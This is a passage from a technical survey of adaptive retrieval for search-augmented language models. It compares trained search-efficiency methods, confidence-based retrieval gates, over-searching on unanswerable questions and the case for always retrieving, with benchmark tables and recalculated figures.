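Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO and tested them on six question sets. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 44.3 on exact match with 1.36 searches per question, compared with 32.9 and 1.52 for Search-R1. The 7-billion-parameter model was only slightly more accurate than Search-R1, 48.0 against 46.8, but it averaged 1.27 searches per question instead of 2.36.

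Removing the efficiency reward from the smaller model raised its searches from 1.36 to 3.28 per question without improving accuracy, which fell slightly to 43.3. Removing the quality reward reduced searches, from 1.83 to 1.25 on Bamboogle. It also lowered F1 by 7.3 points on HotpotQA and 4.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but by only about two to three on the single-hop sets. The two rewards seem to balance each other, although the model still searched without the quality reward.

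AutoSearch learned when to stop searching, but apparently not whether to search at all. It averaged 1.03 to 1.09 searches on each of the three single-hop sets, which is close to always searching once. The reward encourages this because the first intermediate answer comes after the first search, so a model gets the efficiency reward for answering correctly after one search but not for answering correctly without searching.

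A model can also match the reference answer without having enough evidence. One published example asks whether Umm Al-Tuyour, Hama Governorate and Sharqliyya are in the same country. AutoSearch makes one search and correctly answers yes, but the shortened passages that Sun and colleagues print give only Sharqliyya's location. A guess on a yes/no question will match the reference about half the time, and when it does, the reward will treat the search before it as sufficient.

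### AnySearch: one model for any budget

The right penalty for a search depends on the application, but a developer who trains a model with one value of $\lambda$ can't change it afterwards. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called AnySearch to work within any limit given in the prompt.

For the first 100 training steps, before each decision, the program shows the model how many searches remain, and the search limit falls gradually from five to one. For the next 400 steps, the program shows only the limit, once at the start. It chooses limits from one to five, favoring those where the model has recently been least accurate.

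The reward includes a bonus for correct answers that leave part of the budget unused. Let $B$ be the limit, $u$ the number of searches used, and $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ the smallest and largest numbers among the correct attempts in the group. A correct attempt earns

$$0.3\,a\cdot\frac{B-u}{B}\cdot\left(1-\frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)$$

where $a$ is the share of attempts in the group that were correct. With a limit of five, the Versus rollout with one search earns $0.3\times0.5\times0.8\times1=0.12$, and the one with four searches earns nothing, because it is the longest correct attempt. A right answer is worth 0.5, so the bonus is small by comparison. It shrinks further on hard questions, where $a$ is low, so the model has less reason to save searches there.

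With Qwen2.5-7B and a limit of five searches, AnySearch averaged 43.1 on exact match, compared with 39.7 for Search-R1. Sun and colleagues don't report search counts, but dividing accuracy by the number of right answers per search, both of which they report, gives the average number of searches per question. On HotpotQA with a limit of six, AnySearch scored 39.8 with about 1.12 searches per question, and Search-R1 scored 37.5 with about 1.77.

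A further experiment tested the bonus on 2WikiMultihopQA with Qwen3-4B. The adaptive version, which eases the bonus on hard questions, raised accuracy from 34.8 to 37.5 and cut searches from about 1.54 to about 1.10. Keeping the bonus at full strength on hard questions lowered accuracy to 35.4 and barely changed the number of searches.

The bonus seldom made the model stop searching too early. On about 12,500 questions, the model trained with the bonus got 77 wrong that the model trained without it got right, and it had left searches unused in only 41 of those. It got 417 right that the other model got wrong.

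The evidence is weaker for limits above five, which the model had not seen in training. On Bamboogle, accuracy rose from about 40% with a limit of five to about 42% with a limit of eight, a difference of two or three questions out of 125.

### KnowGPO: paying for new facts

*KnowGPO* reduces wasted searches without penalizing searching. Before training, a program breaks each question into the separate facts needed to answer it. For the Versus question, the facts might be that Gianni Versace founded the label and that a gunman killed him. After each search, another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks which of these facts the agent has found. The reward for the search is the number of new facts it found.

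The program compares a search only with others that started from the same set of known facts. If one attempt finds the founder with its first query and another finds nothing, the first query gets the higher advantage, even if both attempts end with the wrong answer. Once an attempt has all the facts, further searches earn no reward, but they aren't penalized either, because the comparison gives them all an advantage of zero. The method therefore mainly discourages unproductive searches made before all the facts are found, and has to rely on the final answer to discourage searches that only confirm them.

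The experiments use Qwen3-8B on research tasks that need many searches. Accuracy was 38.8% on BrowseComp-ZH, against 32.9% with GRPO, and 40.2% on GAIA, against 35.0%. The average numbers of search turns on 500 test questions were:

| Which model solved the question | GRPO turns | KnowGPO turns |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.03 | 6.33 |
| Only KnowGPO | 11.55 | 9.83 |
| Only GRPO | 9.51 | 10.36 |
| Neither | 11.39 | 10.85 |

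The paper presents these numbers as evidence of adaptive searching, with fewer turns when the evidence is sufficient and more when it is scarce. The second and third rows support this only weakly, because in each row one model failed, and that model took more turns. The first row is a fairer comparison because both models succeeded, and KnowGPO used 10% fewer turns.

### Comparing the four designs

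Each method looks better than Search-R1 or GRPO in its own experiments. These are the main results for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| | Test | Score | Searches or turns | Baseline score | Baseline searches or turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSearch | Six sets, exact match | 48.0 | 1.27 | 46.8 | 2.36 |
| SAAS | Seven sets, judged by GPT-4 | 48.7 | 0.97 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| AnySearch | HotpotQA, limit of six | 39.8 | 1.12 | 37.5 | 1.77 |
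| KnowGPO | BrowseComp-ZH; turns where both models succeed | 38.8 | 6.33 | 32.9 | 7.03 |

The methods can't be ranked from the table, because the same baseline gets different results in different papers. On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter instruct version of Search-R1 made 1.19 searches per question in the SAAS experiments and 2.43 in the AutoSearch ones. HiPRAG's average score was 49.8 in the SAAS experiments and 35.9 in the AutoSearch ones. Part of that gap comes from scoring. In one example, HiPRAG correctly answers a yes/no question with a full sentence, which exact match counts as wrong. The savings in searches are therefore more convincing when a paper compares its method with a version that lacks one part than when it compares its method with a rival.

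### Adding a judge to an unchanged model

All these methods require training the search agent further or training a new controller for its searches. Luo left Search-R1 unchanged and trained a separate 2-billion-parameter model to decide when Search-R1 should stop searching. This model reads the question and the passages collected so far, then assesses whether they are sufficient and lists what is missing. If its confidence that they are sufficient exceeds a threshold, the program stops the search and requests an answer.

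Luo calls an early stop safe if Search-R1 would otherwise have searched again and a fixed answering procedure gives the official answer from the passages collected so far. As with AutoSearch, this tests whether the answer is right but not whether the passages support it.

The judge has to be right repeatedly, because the program consults it after every search and the first "stop" is final. If it has a 10% chance of stopping wrongly at each of three points where the evidence is insufficient, the chance of a wrong stop is 27% ($1-0.9^3$). In an early trial, a judge trained only to output "sufficient" or "insufficient" became better at ranking such points, but exact match fell from 36.5 to 31.5 because it stopped too soon. Training it to list the missing information as well raised exact match to 35.5.

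In the main test, on 800 HotpotQA questions, the results were:

| | Search-R1 alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 44.9 | 44.3 |
| Search calls | 2,081 | 2,004 |

The judge saved 77 searches, or 3.7%. Six answers changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, a net loss of five, or one for every 15 searches saved. Under the formula $R=S-\lambda n$, the judge was worth using only if the penalty per search, $\lambda$, is more than about 0.065 of a right answer. The true net loss could plausibly be anywhere from zero to ten answers.

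The judge stopped the search early on 69 questions, and 27 of those stops were unsafe. Most of the unsafe stops didn't lower the score because Search-R1 would have got the question wrong anyway. Luo had set the threshold so that at least 90% of stops would be right on 100 validation questions, but that estimate was based on only 11 stops. On the test questions, 62% of stops were right.

The judge also found a safe early stop on only 42 of the 294 questions that had one. In Luo's earlier sample of 200 questions, stopping at the ideal point on every question would have removed 25% of searches without changing any right answer.

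### What the experiments leave out

All of these methods except KnowGPO were trained and tested on questions that Wikipedia can answer. SAAS, AutoSearch, AnySearch and Luo's judge all use the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so skipping a search never means missing more recent news. This matters most for SAAS, whose classes can go out of date in the same way as Adapt-LLM's labels. If the model has memorized a reference answer that is now outdated, SAAS will penalize it for looking up the current one. Repeating the measurement during training doesn't prevent this, because it only tracks changes in the model.

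Every method also needs a known answer to determine whether a search was useful. None of these experiments covers questions that have no answer, or open-ended reports, where no single intermediate answer can show that there is enough evidence.

Most of the rewards count only the number of calls, although Guo and colleagues also include retrieval time. AnySearch acknowledges that searches take time and money and add load to the system. It defends counting calls by citing Google's price of $5 per 1,000 searches, which makes one search as expensive as 50,000 tokens of output from Qwen2.5-7B. But this comparison depends on the model. At the $2.19 per million output tokens that Guo and colleagues use for the full DeepSeek-R1, a search costs the same as about 2,300 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily write while deciding whether to search.

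Counting calls also ignores how much text each one returns. In the AnySearch experiments, retrieved passages made up 50% to 70% of all tokens, so a search that returns ten long pages would take far more computation to process than one that returns three short passages. The count also leaves out the computation used in deciding whether to search again. Luo's judge runs after each search, and the reported saving of 3.7% doesn't include its computation.

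The Wikipedia experiments also involve few searches. They mostly allow four or five and average between one and three. The agents that Liu and Zhu studied made many more, so a good stopping rule could save much more there. KnowGPO comes closest to that setting, but it has no explicit penalty for searching.

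## Adaptive retrieval compared with always retrieving

Always retrieving needs no training and no threshold. A gate, which is any rule that decides question by question whether to retrieve, is worth building only if it gives better answers than a fixed choice, or equally good answers using fewer resources. The fixed choice can be to always retrieve or to never retrieve, and never retrieving is sometimes better.

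### The most a gate can gain

Write $c$ for a model's closed-book accuracy, $\rho^+$ for the rescue rate and $\rho^-$ for the harm rate. Retrieving for every question adds the rescued answers and loses the harmed ones:

$$A_{\text{always}}=c+\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A perfect gate retrieves for every question that retrieval would rescue and skips every question that it would harm. On the remaining questions, the model is right both ways or wrong both ways, so the choice doesn't affect accuracy:

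$$A_{\text{perfect}}=c+\rho^+$$

The perfect gate therefore beats always retrieving by $\rho^-$ and never retrieving by $\rho^+$. Its lead over the better of these two fixed choices is the smaller rate, $\min(\rho^+,\rho^-)$. Dong and colleagues prove this and give the rates for TriviaQA with five passages per question. In percent, with small mismatches due to rounding:

| | Closed-book | Rescue | Harm | Always retrieving | Perfect gate | Lead over better fixed choice |
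|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, passage pools | 54.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 55.5 | 68.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 9.2 | 15.8 | 61.6 | 77.4 | 9.2 |

With the small pools supplied with each question, even a perfect gate would score only 3.7 points higher than always retrieving. When the same model searches Wikipedia, the difference is 13.2 points. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect gate would beat always retrieving by 15.8 points, but never retrieving would achieve 6.6 points of that gain.

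Real gates make mistakes. Suppose a gate skips a share $s_h$ of the questions that retrieval would harm and a share $s_r$ of those it would rescue. Its lead over always retrieving is

$$s_h\,\rho^--s_r\,\rho^+$$

which is positive only if $s_h/s_r$ is greater than $\rho^+/\rho^-$. With the pools, that ratio is 9.1, so the gate has to skip harmed questions at more than nine times the rate at which it skips rescued ones. For Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia the ratio is 1.1, and a weak signal is enough.

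The ceiling applies to a single choice between answering closed-book and reading one fixed set of passages. A system that searches again with a better query can exceed that ceiling because it reads different passages. Reading in stages may also help in itself. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on chemistry questions that take up to four steps. Searching in stages consistently beat giving the model all the necessary passages at once, by up to 25.6 points. They first removed questions that the models could answer from memory, so the result is evidence for repeated searching but not for skipping searches.

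### Why retrieval makes right answers wrong

Most of the harm from retrieval comes from passages that don't contain the answer. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), a model drafts an answer and then revises it after reading retrieved passages. Revision made 16–21% of the correct drafts wrong when no passage contained a known form of the right answer, but only 2–3% when at least three passages did.

The prompt can also reduce accuracy. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) was about six points more accurate without retrieval than with ordinary retrieved passages. Without passages, it could answer that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but when given passages that didn't mention this, it replied that it had too little information. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The paper attributes this to instructions that restricted the model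 to the evidence, so a prompt that let it use its own knowledge might have reduced accuracy less.

Telling a small model to use retrieved passages only if they are useful doesn't always help. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave a 3-billion-parameter model this instruction. It scored 12.5, compared with 12.0 when told to answer from the passages and 19.5 without retrieval.

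Pandey also separates questions by whether the model already knew the answer. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5% of the questions correctly. Retrieval made 51.2% of those answers wrong and corrected 8.0% of the others. As shares of all questions, the harm rate is $0.185\times51.2\%=9.5\%$ and the rescue rate is $0.815\times8.0\%=6.5\%$, so retrieval lowers accuracy by 3.0 points.

But Pandey's index held only about 2% of Wikipedia, and the top five passages contained the answer for 16.3% of the questions. The model also ran at reduced numerical precision. Jin and colleagues found that one retrieval from a full copy of Wikipedia more than doubled the same model's score on Natural Questions. A developer can therefore learn little about one system from rescue and harm rates measured on another, and has to measure those rates on the intended questions, passages and prompt.

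### Comparing at the same budget

Papers on adaptive retrieval usually compare a gate with a system that reads five or more passages for every question. Dong and colleagues point out that a system can also read fewer passages without a gate, either by reading one, two or three for every question or by retrieving for a random share of the questions. A gate that reads half a passage per question on average should therefore beat retrieving one passage for a random half of the questions. On TriviaQA with passage pools, random retrieval scores $(54.1+77.7)/2=65.9$, where 54.1 is the accuracy without retrieval and 77.7 is the accuracy with one passage.

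Their experiment covers seven settings of about 2,000 questions each. The questions come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of questions that people typed into Bing. The adaptive policy goes like this:

1. The model answers closed-book, and the program computes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.
2. If this confidence score is above a threshold, the closed-book answer stands.
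3. Otherwise, the model answers again with one or five passages. Some versions use a second threshold to choose between one and five.

Each policy must stay within a cap on the average number of passages per question. Dong and colleagues chose thresholds and simple rules on four-fifths of the questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. The last three columns give the adaptive policy's lead, in points, over the best simple rule with the same cap. In the final column, the simple rule may also use two or three passages.

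| | Closed-book | Five passages | Rescue | Harm | Cap 0.5 | Cap 2 | Cap 2, more depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pools | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 | +7.5 | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pools | 23.7 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 2.1 | +5.4 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pools | 14.7 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 2.8 | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | +3.7 | +5.1 | +5.1 |
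| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 23.7 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 | +2.9 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 34.8 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.6 |

At an average of half a passage per question, the adaptive policy scored higher in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. Some questions have to go without retrieval at this cap, and choosing them by confidence works better than choosing them at random. These gains can exceed $\min(\rho^+,\rho^-)$ because a system that can't retrieve for every question misses many rescues, and a gate can recover some of them.

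The gate's advantage with pools almost disappears once the budget allows a passage for every question. Reading two or three passages every time is then at least as good as choosing between zero, one and five. The gate keeps a substantial lead only in two of the four Wikipedia settings. This matches the comparison of 35 methods by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, in which a simple uncertainty score helped on TriviaQA but hardly at all on HotpotQA.

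One of the two large Wikipedia gains depends on how the answers are scored. For Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions, the gain is 3.5 points under the looser criterion but only 0.6 under exact match and 0.4 under F1. The model writes longer answers when it reads passages, and the looser criterion favors longer answers. The gain for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA is about five points under all three measures.

### What confidence can predict

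Let $D(q)$ be the effect of retrieval on question $q$: +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 if nothing changes. Let $S$ be the set of questions for which the gate retrieves. Compared with retrieving for an equally large random set, the gate gains

$$\text{Cov}\big(\mathbf 1[q\in S],\,D(q)\big)$$

where $\mathbf 1[q\in S]$ is 1 if $q$ is in the set and 0 otherwise. For example, take four questions with effects +1, +1, 0 and −1. A gate that retrieves for the first two gains two right answers. Retrieving for a random two gains half of the total effect, which is 0.5 on average. The gate's lead is 1.5 answers out of four, or 0.375, and the covariance is $0.5-0.5\times0.25=0.375$.

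A useful signal has to rank questions by how retrieval would change the answer, not by how difficult they are. Dong and colleagues measured how well low confidence separated questions where retrieval corrected a wrong answer from those where it made a right answer wrong. Across seven settings, AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74 for retrieving the first passage, but between 0.44 and 0.58, close to chance, for going from one passage to five. Confidence can therefore help a model decide whether to retrieve, but not how many passages to read.

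This explains the results with pools. With a cap of two passages on Natural Questions, choosing perfectly which questions to skip retrieval for would gain only 1.7 points, while choosing perfectly between one and five passages would gain 8.8. Confidence can't be used to make the second choice. The retriever's relevance scores were a better guide to it, with an AUROC of 0.69, although not on TriviaQA or Wikipedia.

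Room for improvement doesn't guarantee a gain either. For Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions with Wikipedia, a perfect policy limited to two passages would add 14.3 points, but the actual gate added only 0.6. Retrieval raises this model's accuracy from 23.7 to 32.3 on average, so the gate gives up an expected benefit each time it skips a search. The gate's best result was with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, where it achieved only 30% of the possible gain.

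### Paying for the closed-book attempt

A gate based on confidence has to generate a closed-book answer to every question, even when it then retrieves. Dong and colleagues call this answer a probe and timed it on an Nvidia H100, one question at a time. The last two columns compare the adaptive policy with simple rules that take the same time on average.

| | Probe (ms) | One passage (ms) | Five passages (ms) | Lead at equal time, cap 0.5 | Lead at equal time, cap 2 |
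|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pools | 107 | 146 | 276 | −6.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pools | 141 | 166 | 259 | −16.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pools | 185 | 196 | 275 | −6.2 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 107 | 132 | 201 | +3.1 | +4.4 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 141 | 166 | 240 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 394 | 502 | 795 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 645 | 671 | 1,037 | +1.1 | +3.2 |

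The probe takes nearly as long as answering with one passage because the model writes tokens much more slowly than it reads them. On Natural Questions with pools, the adaptive policy with a cap of half a passage takes about 224 milliseconds per question ($141+0.5\times166$) and scores about 48. With a simple rule, the model can read at least one passage for every question and five for most in the same time, and it scores about 64.

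If a gate skips a share $s$ of questions, the probe takes $T_0$ and answering with $k$ passages takes $T_k$, then the gate is faster than always retrieving only if

$$T_0+(1-s)\,T_k<T_k\quad\text{or}\quad s>\frac{T_0}{T_k}$$

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the gate has to skip retrieval on 81% of questions to be faster than reading one passage, or on 53% to be faster than reading five. It kept its lead only in the three settings where it skipped retrieval on most questions (61%, 60% and 86% at a cap of two passages).

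These figures assume a very fast search. Dong and colleagues counted 18 milliseconds for retrieving one passage from an index held in GPU memory. If a web search took one second, the break-even share for a one-passage gate would fall from 81% to about 10%. A server that handles many questions at once would also make the probe take relatively less time. A model trained with a penalty for searches can decide whether to search as it writes, so it needs no separate closed-book answer.

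Thresholds also need labelled questions. With only 60, the gate gained 4.9 points for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia at a cap of two passages, but it lost 0.9 to 1.8 points with pools. Finding the fastest policy was harder. Dong and colleagues simulated a developer who labels 400 questions and picks the fastest policy that seems within one point of the best fixed rule. In the same Wikipedia setting, the chosen policy missed this one-point target on the remaining questions in 56% of trials. A more cautious selection rule reduced this to 10%.

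### Questions that have no answer

Rescue and harm rates can be measured only on questions that have a right answer. Users also ask questions that have none, and the model should abstain from answering those. A confidence-based gate may handle them badly, because the model's uncertainty triggers a search that can't find an answer.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state). Each kind has answerable counterparts of similar length and wording. Nine models answered with and without a Wikipedia search tool,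 which they could use up to ten times per question.

| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |

GPT-4o mini judged the responses. On a sample of 100, its verdict on abstention matched a person's 84 times.

The averages overstate the harm to abstention for most models because one small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi K2 improved slightly. The published average of 54.7% is also slightly too high, since the nine individual scores average 53.6%. If a wrong answer and a wrong abstention count equally, search increases the total number of correct responses unless more than about two-thirds of users' questions are unanswerable. But an invented answer may do more harm than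 an unnecessary "I don't know", which would lower that threshold.

Allowing o4-mini more searches improved its overall accuracy only up to a point. Accuracy was 57.4% with no searches allowed, 59.9% with one, 60.9% with three and 60.1% with nineteen. Correct abstentions fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with nineteen.

In a separate analysis of six models, Xie and colleagues took questions the models had answered correctly and cut off the searches early to see how many were needed. The models averaged 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough. GPT-4o mini abstained less often after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, but not after a series of unanswerable ones.

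### The cost of a correct response

Xie and colleagues measure efficiency as tokens per correct response, where a correct abstention also counts:

$$\text{TPC}=\frac{\sum_q\big(g_q+0.25\,x_q+500\,n_q\big)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the number it reads, including retrieved passages, and $n_q$ the number of searches. A response with 200 written tokens, 2,000 read tokens and two searches has a weighted total of $200+500+1{,}000=1{,}700$. If half of such responses are correct, TPC is 3,400, because the totals for wrong responses are included.

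Xie and colleagues count each search as 500 output tokens, which is too low. They base their costs on $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per 1,000 searches, and at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. In their published figures, search doubles the average cost of a correct response from 382 tokens to 765. The corrected price would add several thousand tokens to the second figure.

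Six of the models also searched other collections:

| Collection | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Web pages without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

Noisy retrieval mainly made the models search more. With the web pages, the cost rose 3.6-fold, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.3 points. Models nearly always abstained when every retrieved document indicated that the question had no answer. But such documents made up only 13–22% of the results for unanswerable questions, because people seldom write pages explaining that something is unknown.

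The same six models tested four remedies on the 2025 copy of Wikipedia:

| Remedy | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Telling the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Showing examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Having the model first judge whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Adding documents that describe questions as unanswerable | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

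The three changes to prompting raised correct abstentions by 10 to 13 points and lowered correct answers by less than two. For most models, search made a smaller difference than this, so a large part of the problem seems to be that models don't treat declining to answer as an option. Even with the best remedy, they tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

### Stronger models have less to gain

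Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that the purpose of adaptive retrieval changes as models improve. For weak models it removes distracting text, while for strong ones it mainly saves cost. Their system always retrieves ten passages. A separate 7-billion-parameter model then keeps the useful ones, or none at all. The scores below average three question sets with different measures:

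| Answering model | No passages | Ten passages | Passages kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 12.6 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 21.9 | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 34.5 | 35.3 | 35.6 |

Filtering clearly helped Alpaca, the weakest model, and slightly harmed Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o did about equally well with all the passages, with the filtered ones and with none, so the main benefit of filtering for it is having less to read. Weaker models didn't always gain more, since filtering harmed GPT-3.5 more than the newer models. The filter has to read all ten passages itself, so filtering saves little reading overall unless the answering model is larger than the filter. It also saves no searches, because the system retrieves every time.

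Feng and colleagues attribute the shift to stronger models being better at ignoring irrelevant text, but Dong and colleagues' figures don't support this. When given five Wikipedia passages, Qwen3-8B got 24% of the TriviaQA questions it had answered correctly closed-book wrong, and Qwen3-32B got 23% wrong. On Natural Questions, the figures were 35% and 36%. The larger model was no more robust, but it had more correct closed-book answers that the passages could change. Both models had reasoning switched off, however, and reasoning may help a model check what it reads.

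*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) tested how well models recognize signs of risk, and also found that retrieval helped small models most. GPT-4.1 nano improved sharply and came close to larger models, while the larger models gained little and sometimes changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. As models store more facts, never retrieving becomes a stronger baseline for stable knowledge, so a gate that decides when to retrieve has to outperform both never retrieving and always retrieving.

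### When an optional search tool goes unused

Models rarely need to look up a fact to solve a mathematics problem, so these problems are a useful test of unnecessary retrieval. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on school problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from MATH-500. In one version, the program put five retrieved texts before each problem, while in another the model could search a collection of mathematical texts as it worked.

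| | No retrieval | Always retrieving | Optional search | Problems searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 7.0% |
| MATH-500 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 50.6 | 38.8% |

Unrequested texts lowered the score on both sets, while optional search raised it. But the searches themselves contributed little. On MATH-500, retrieval helped on 25 problems and hurt on 25 others. In one of the successes, the model had assumed without search that $x^4+4$ couldn't be factored, and a lookup supplied the identity it needed.

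Since the helpful and harmful searches cancel out, the gain of 32 right answers on MATH-500 must come from problems where the model didn't search. Shakya and colleagues compare its 63.7% accuracy on those problems with the 44.2% that the version without retrieval scored on all the problems, including the harder ones that prompted a search. Based on the published counts, the version without retrieval got about 53% on the unsearched problems, so the difference on the same problems is about ten points. That difference may come from the different prompt. A control with the same prompt and the search tool disabled, like the one for Toolformer, would show whether the option to search had any effect.

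The model searched more often on harder problems, from 14.0% at the easiest level to 60.4% at the hardest. At the hardest level, however, it scored 21.6 with optional search, below the 23.9 it scored without retrieval. Its decision to search depended more on a problem's difficulty than on whether a search would solve it.

Having a tool available can also make a model answer fewer questions, even when it doesn't call the tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2% of a set of questions without tools, but 63.5% when they had a related tool they didn't need. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in 7.8% of trials. Adding a sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 points, but models then sometimes failed to use the tool when they needed it.

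Other models search for information they already have. *LLM within MCP Matters* (2026) put the necessary data in the instructions given to 24 models. Without a search tool, 23 of them used the data in at least 98% of trials. With a search tool, nine used the data in fewer than 15% of trials. The paper suggests that training on tasks that reward successful tool calls could teach this habit. Letting a model decide when to search can therefore change how it uses information it already has, so developers have to test whether offering the tool changes answers that were already right.

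### The case for always retrieving

A fixed rule is simple to build and easy to test. *Agentic Large Language Models* acknowledges this advantage, although it favors adaptive methods. A fixed rule also has no threshold to tune when the model or the questions change. The search can start as soon as the question arrives, while a confidence-based gate has to wait for a closed-book answer.

Always retrieving also gives every answer a possible source. A closed-book answer may be right, but the user has no passage to check it against. The accuracy scores in these experiments don't measure whether an answer has a source, so they understate the value of retrieval wherever users need citations.

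Confident errors are another reason to retrieve. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers that models gave despite having the right knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of these answers had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. A gate based on confidence skips the search for such answers. Always retrieving gives the model a chance to correct them, but it can also turn right answers into wrong ones.

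The case for always retrieving is strongest for facts that have changed, because confidence signals barely detect them. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several retrieval triggers, each set to select 20% of questions, and measured the share of outdated facts each one caught. Random selection would catch 20% on average. SeaKR's uncertainty score caught 22%, and another score based on internal confidence caught 16%.

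Commercial models search more reliably when the question hints that the answer is recent. In the tests by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of the news questions that contained a cue such as a year. Without a cue, they searched on 82% and 77%. Mistral Small searched on 34% with a cue and 2% without. Grok and Mistral had instructions to search only for current or obscure information, which probably made them search less. GPT-5 mini had no such instructions and still failed to search on almost a fifth of the questions without a cue.

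Always retrieving keeps answers current only if the collection is current. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents can overturn correct answers, and that adding dates changed little. Large models responded almost perfectly if the text explicitly stated when its information stopped applying. Always retrieving from an old index can therefore lead a model to answer with an older fact than the one in its weights.

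A system can also retrieve every time and decide afterwards whether to use the passages. On Wikipedia, the retriever's relevance scores separated cases where retrieval corrected a wrong answer from cases where it spoiled a right one about as well as the model's confidence did, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.76. Deciding afterwards could avoid some of the harm while still letting the system use new facts, but it doesn't reduce the number of searches.

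### Choosing between them

Several of these conditions can apply at once and favor different approaches. For instance, a model may know most of the stable facts about a company but still need to look up its current prices, so a developer may want different rules for different kinds of question.

| | Favors always retrieving | Favors adaptive retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of passages | They usually contain the answer, and the harm rate is a few percent | They often miss the answer, and rescue and harm rates are both high |
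| Search budget | At least one passage per question | Fewer searches than questions |
| Cost of deciding | A closed-book attempt takes about as long as retrieving and reading | Searches are slow or expensive compared with a closed-book attempt |
| What the model knows | Few of the answers | Most of the answers, so it can skip most searches |
| Kind of fact | Changes often, and the collection is up to date | Stable, or the collection is older than the model's knowledge |
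| Kind of task | Each question needs one lookup | Some questions need no lookup and others need several |
| Sources | Users need a citation for every answer | Users only need the answer |
| Unanswerable questions | Rare | Common, and the system can abstain as well as skip the search |
| Labelled questions | Too few to set a threshold reliably | Several hundred that resemble real use |
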